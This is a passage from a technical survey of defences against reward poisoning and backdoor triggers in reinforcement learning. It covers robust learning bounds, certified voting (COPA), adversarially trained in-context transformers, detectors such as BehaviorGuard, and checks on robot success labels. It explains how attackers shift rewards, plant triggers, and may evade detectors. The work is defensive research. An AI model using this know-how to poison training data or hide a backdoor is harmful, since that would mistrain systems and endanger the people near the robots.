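A loss of order C is unavoidable. If an attacker makes yielding and pushing past look equally good for C episodes, the learner gets no information from them, and in some version of the task it will choose the worse action at least half the time. Wei and colleagues report that their bound matches a lower bound from another 2021 paper. The limit on corruption matters too. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a result that the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with episode length when an adversary can choose the transitions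 in every episode.

These simple formulas leave out large factors. For one of the component algorithms, Wei and colleagues' bound multiplies C by the number of states and actions. With 20 states, two actions and 100 corrupted deliveries, the bound is about 5,400 of the possible 10,000, not counting a further factor that grows with episode length.

### What counts as corruption

The √T + C guarantee does not rule out the attack on the corridor robot in which the attacker subtracts 0.5 only when the robot yields. That attack changes rewards by a total of only 50 over 10,000 episodes, but the guarantee measures tampering differently from that total.

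Wei and colleagues assume that the adversary fixes the false rewards for an episode before the learner acts. They measure the corruption in each episode by the largest change to any action's reward, even if the learner never takes that action. The corridor attacker therefore corrupts every episode by 0.5, and C is 5,000. The bound then allows a loss of about 5,100, which is more than the roughly 3,960 that the attack causes (0.4 in each of the 9,900 episodes in which the robot pushes past). An attack can require little of the attacker and still be far too large for the learner's guarantee to be useful. This comparison is an inference from the definitions.

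Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, assume that an attacker can corrupt up to a share ε of the episodes. In those episodes, the attacker sees the action and its result, then can replace the reward and the next state with anything. They proved that for any learner there is a task in which, with a probability of at least 1/4, it fails to come within ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this gap is ε/2 of the highest possible value, so corrupting 1% of episodes can leave the learner short by 0.5% of that value, however much data it has.

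They also proved that unmodified natural policy gradient, a relative of PPO, has some protection. If the false rewards stay between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss grows with √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted episodes, and the learner does not need to know ε. The constants are again large. For a small task with two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 10, the highest possible value, only when the attacker corrupts less than about 0.05% of episodes, even under the most favourable conditions and ignoring logarithmic factors.

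The proof of this guarantee assumes that training episodes start from a varied set of states and actions, so the learner keeps trying everything. The attacker then has to keep correcting it, as with the corridor robot that never stops exploring. Continued exploration is therefore a defence, but it requires a physical robot to repeatedly try actions that look bad, some of which are dangerous.

When false rewards have no fixed range, Zhang and colleagues add a filter. It measures how much each record shifts the learner's estimates, finds the direction in which these shifts vary most, discards records that are extreme in that direction, and repeats. The loss then grows with the fourth root of ε, which is a weaker guarantee.

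In tests on six simulated control tasks, an attacker corrupted 1% of episodes, reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. TRPO, the standard method, failed on every task, while a version with a neural form of the filter did about as well as TRPO without an attack. In a demonstration with a multiplier of 100, TRPO taught Half-Cheetah to run backwards, while the filtered version still taught it to run forwards. On the hardest task, however, TRPO coped without the filter when the multiplier was 4 or less.

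The filter caught more of the false data as the attack became larger. A false success label changes a 0 to a 1, which is an ordinary value, so it probably would not stand out. The filter also uses a lot of memory and time on large networks.

Learning from a fixed log is harder to protect, because the learner cannot collect more data about a suspicious action. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a loss of order H · S · A · ε is unavoidable, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the fraction of records corrupted. A task with ten steps, 20 states and four actions has 80 state-action pairs. If the log covers them evenly, an attacker who may corrupt 1% of all records can corrupt 80% of the records for one pair. The formula in the proof then gives a loss of about 1, where no policy can achieve a return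 above 10.

### Working backwards from the attack

Banihashem and colleagues' defence relies on the assumption that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead by a gap ε. The learner receives a complete set of poisoned rewards for a small task and knows how the environment responds to actions.

Such an attack leaves a trace, because the alternatives the attacker had to push down end up exactly ε behind the target policy. In the corridor, the true rewards are 1.0 for yielding and 0.6 for pushing past. An attacker who wants pushing past to lead by ε = 0.1 would shift each reward by 0.25, so the robot receives 0.75 for yielding and 0.85 for pushing past. A defence that assumes an attack of this kind can infer that the true rewards are 0.75 + α and 0.85 − α for some α ≥ 0.

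The defence picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all these possibilities. If the robot yields less than half the time, a large α makes its true reward arbitrarily low. If it yields at least half the time, the worst case is α = 0, where yielding more slightly lowers the reward. The robot therefore yields exactly half the time and earns 0.80 under the true rewards, compared with 0.6 without the defence and 1.0 with unpoisoned rewards.

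Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy always earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In the corridor both figures are 0.80. Under extra conditions, they also prove a limit on the loss compared with following the attacker's policy. The defence halves the loss in the corridor, from 0.4 to 0.2, but the robot is still unsafe because it pushes past every second person.

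In a simulated task with four states, the defended policy scored 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.34 for the best policy. The paper's caption appears to swap the scores of the attacker's policy under the true and poisoned rewards. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence, because the gaps were no longer exactly equal.

The learner has to guess an upper limit for ε. If it guesses 0.05 and the attacker used 0.1, the defence returns the attacker's policy. If it guesses too high and nobody has tampered with the rewards, it may reject the best policy. An attacker who knows the guess can choose a larger ε, although that requires more tampering. A person in a corridor would also not leave the trace this defence looks for, because false labels on some deliveries are not the smallest possible change to a reward table.

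### Training against an attacker

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a learned defence for a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer learns a new task from the history of its own actions and rewards, without changing its weights, so an attacker can mislead it after deployment by falsifying the rewards in that history.

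The transformer trained on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. Each attacker learned which false rewards would lower the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learned to predict the best action from the poisoned history.

In the main test, the learner chose among five actions 500 times, and the attacker falsified the reward on 40% of steps. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167. The table shows average regret over ten runs. Each learner faced an attacker trained specifically against it.

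| Learner | Regret without an attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| A robust method that ignores the highest and lowest rewards for each action | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Transformer without attack training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |

Training the transformer against attackers more than halved its regret under attack and raised its regret without an attack by only 1.5. However, these attackers added a fixed amount to the reward for each action. In a separate comparison, an attacker that reacted to the learner's behaviour raised the regret of the same defence to 88.1. Training against reactive attackers lowered this to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

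On a small grid with two goals, the attack-trained transformer earned 242 per episode under attack and 267 without, while the transformer without attack training earned 144 under attack and 307 without. Natural policy gradient, which had 100 episodes to learn each task, earned 229 under attack and 242 without, a drop of only about 5%. This fits the proof that false rewards within a limited range do limited harm to natural policy gradient.

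The method needs someone to supply the best action during training. Replacing 30% of these actions with the second-best action raised regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2. The attackers in these tests only tried to lower the reward, not to teach a chosen behaviour. The robot fleets described earlier learn by updating their networks, so they could not adopt this defence directly.

### Certificates for policies trained on a poisoned log

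A certificate is a guarantee computed for one particular policy. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for computing certificates in offline reinforcement learning on poisoned data. The developer splits the log into parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed calculation on each recorded attempt determines which part it goes into, so tampering with one attempt does not move any others to a different part.

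An attacker who adds or removes one attempt can change only one part of the training data, and therefore only one policy's vote. Replacing an attempt counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part. Each changed vote can narrow the winning action's lead by two, so K changes cannot alter the result if the lead is more than 2K. If 40 of 50 policies vote to yield and 10 vote to push past, the lead is 30 and the decision withstands up to 14 changes.

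With the 50 parts that Wu and colleagues used in their main tests, even a unanimous vote withstands only 24 changes, or 12 replaced attempts, however large the log is. In a log of 10,000 attempts, 24 changes are at most 0.24% of the data. Decisions with a narrower lead withstand fewer changes.

Splitting the data into more parts raises the number of changes the defence can tolerate but leaves less data for each policy. A log of 300 delivery attempts split into 50 parts would in theory tolerate changes to 8% of the data, but each policy would learn from only six attempts. If attempts are assigned to parts without using the success label, a false label affects only one vote. Wu and colleagues did not test that variation.

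The method was tested on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a simulated highway. The guarantees were strongest in Freeway, where the good action often stays the same for several steps, so counting votes over recent steps increased the winning action's lead. This did not generally help in the other two environments, where the right action changes more quickly.

The method can also certify a minimum total reward by searching every sequence of events that the poisoning could cause. This search assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which is not true in a corridor with people in it.

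The basic certificate guarantees only that the robot acts as it would have without the tampering, not that the action is good. It does not apply if the attacker can alter the training program. Voting also requires a list of possible actions, whereas most robots use continuous actions. Training and running 50 copies of a large vision-language-action model would be very expensive. The certificate also covers only one fixed log. If a poisoned policy collects new data, one early change could affect attempts in many parts.

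### Removing a trigger or catching its effects

Defences against backdoors usually protect a developer who has received a finished policy and did not see it trained. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues published a method that cleans the observations without retraining the policy. The developer records observations in an environment known to be free of triggers and calculates the directions in which they normally vary. During use, the software removes any part of an observation that lies outside those directions before passing it to the policy.

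The guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely outside the normal directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) states this assumption, along with a limit on the size of the triggered observations. It applies the idea to software that controls mobile phone networks, where the defence fully restored performance with as few as eight clean samples. A backdoor that responds to a rare but natural state, like the head angle of the simulated Hopper described earlier, would probably violate the assumption about directions.

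Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared the projection method with their own, which watches the policy's actions. They first record the probability that each action normally receives, and how much it varies. A drift score then measures how far the current probabilities are from normal:

drift score = ½ × sum over actions of ((current probability − usual probability) / usual spread)²

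If an action usually has a probability of 0.10 with a spread of 0.05 and suddenly gets 0.90, that action alone adds 128 to the drift score. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the software replaces the policy's action with a reference action half of the time until the drift ends.

The table shows average scores in three Atari games. The attacks were variants of TrojDRL.

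| Game | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger | BehaviorGuard, no trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 212 | 221 | 465 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 282 | 429 | 775 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 902 | 825 | 1,673 | 1,656 |

The projection method limited the damage from the trigger, but it cut the score by roughly half or more when there was no trigger. BehaviorGuard restored normal performance in all three games, and where it scored above the normal level, the difference is within the variation between episodes. Yu and colleagues ran these tests of a competing method themselves, and projection might do better with better settings. Running 1,000 episodes took about 14 minutes without a defence, 16 with BehaviorGuard and 77 with projection. Preparation took a further 19 minutes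 for BehaviorGuard and 56 for projection.

Retraining the backdoored policy was less reliable. It restored the triggered score to 752 in Space Invaders but only to 309 in Breakout, and it barely helped in Pong. A robot that keeps learning from clean data may therefore lose a backdoor slowly or not at all.

BehaviorGuard would be hard to use on a corridor robot. Its reference action is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs, which suits a game that starts the same way each time. In a corridor with people, the most common action at step 40 could be the wrong one. BehaviorGuard also has a five-step delay, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second would follow the trigger for half a second before the software intervened, long enough to hit someone nearby.

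The method needs clean runs for comparison, and developers may have to repeat them when the surroundings or the policy change. In the single-agent tests, the agent chose from a short list of actions, and Yu and colleagues leave continuous actions for future work. They have not tested the method against attackers who train the backdoor to keep the drift score low. Some published backdoors have evaded published detectors, so a policy that passes one detector may still contain a backdoor.

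### Checking the success signal

All of these defences accept the data as they arrive and try to limit the harm. A developer can also make false success labels harder to produce. The support for the following checks comes from arithmetic, the systems described earlier and experiments with accidental errors, not from tests in which someone tried to deceive a physical robot.

| Check | What supports it |
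|---|---|
| Independent checks that must agree | Used in *ENPIRE* for accuracy, and proposed here as protection against an attacker |
| Human audit of a random sample of labels | Proposal, with a detection rate that can be calculated |
| Fresh negative examples for the classifier | Tested on a physical arm against accidental errors |
| Limits on the influence of one site | Voting is proved for fixed logs, and splitting the votes by site is a proposal |

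**Independent checks.** Suppose a camera classifier and a force sensor each mistakenly accept 5% of failures. If their errors are independent and both must accept an attempt for it to count as a success, only 0.25% of failures pass. But the errors are often correlated. In the drawer experiment, training with either of two reward models made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, so requiring both to agree might have helped little. A sensor on the drawer would have a different weakness from a camera, since someone would have to handle the drawer to fool it.

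Requiring agreement also produces more false failures. If two checks each independently miss 10% of real successes, together they miss 19%. An attacker who wants careful deliveries to count as failures needs to fool only one check. Sending disagreements to a person would avoid this but take more work.

**Audits.** An operator could compare recordings of a random sample of attempts with their labels. In the 96-robot run of 9,834 attempts, reviewing 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label if 1% were false. A small attack on one situation is harder to find. In the corridor example, a robot makes 300 deliveries and meets the targeted situation 30 times, and four false labels were often enough for the attack to succeed. Reviewing 30 of the 300 deliveries at random would find at least one of the four about 35% of the time, while reviewing 15 of the 30 corridor deliveries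 would do so about 95% of the time with half as many reviews. Audits are therefore most useful where the robot is choosing between methods with similar success rates.

An audit compares the label with what happened, so it would accept a failure label on an attempt that a person physically spoiled, because the attempt did fail. The reviewer would also have to look for interference. In a system that learns as continuously as *Learning while Deploying*, a false label would reach the policy before any audit, so the developer would need to be able to remove the label later and retrain from an earlier version of the policy.

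VICE adds fresh negative examples while the robot learns, but it still relies on the original success examples being correct. A developer should therefore restrict who can supply those examples and record where each came from.

Dropping the highest and lowest site reports for each method before averaging protects against one dishonest site. Suppose 16 sites report how often each method works, and the careful method really succeeds 90% of the time and the hasty one 88%. If one site reports 0% for the careful method and 100% for the hasty one, the averages become 84.4% and 88.8%, so the hasty method looks better. Dropping the highest and lowest reports restores 90% and 88%. Dropping two at each end would protect against two dishonest sites. The defence fails when many sites are dishonest, much as the robust method in the table above failed when the attacker falsified 40% of the rewards.

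A developer could also apply COPA's voting across sites by training one policy on each site's data. A person at one site could then change only one vote, however many labels they falsified. This guarantee would require reliable records of which site each attempt came from.

Both methods treat unusual sites as suspicious. The limit would stop the fleet from learning to open the awkward glass door that only one building has. The developer could let data from that building change only the robots that work there. Someone who falsified labels at the door could still mistrain those robots, but not the rest of the fleet.
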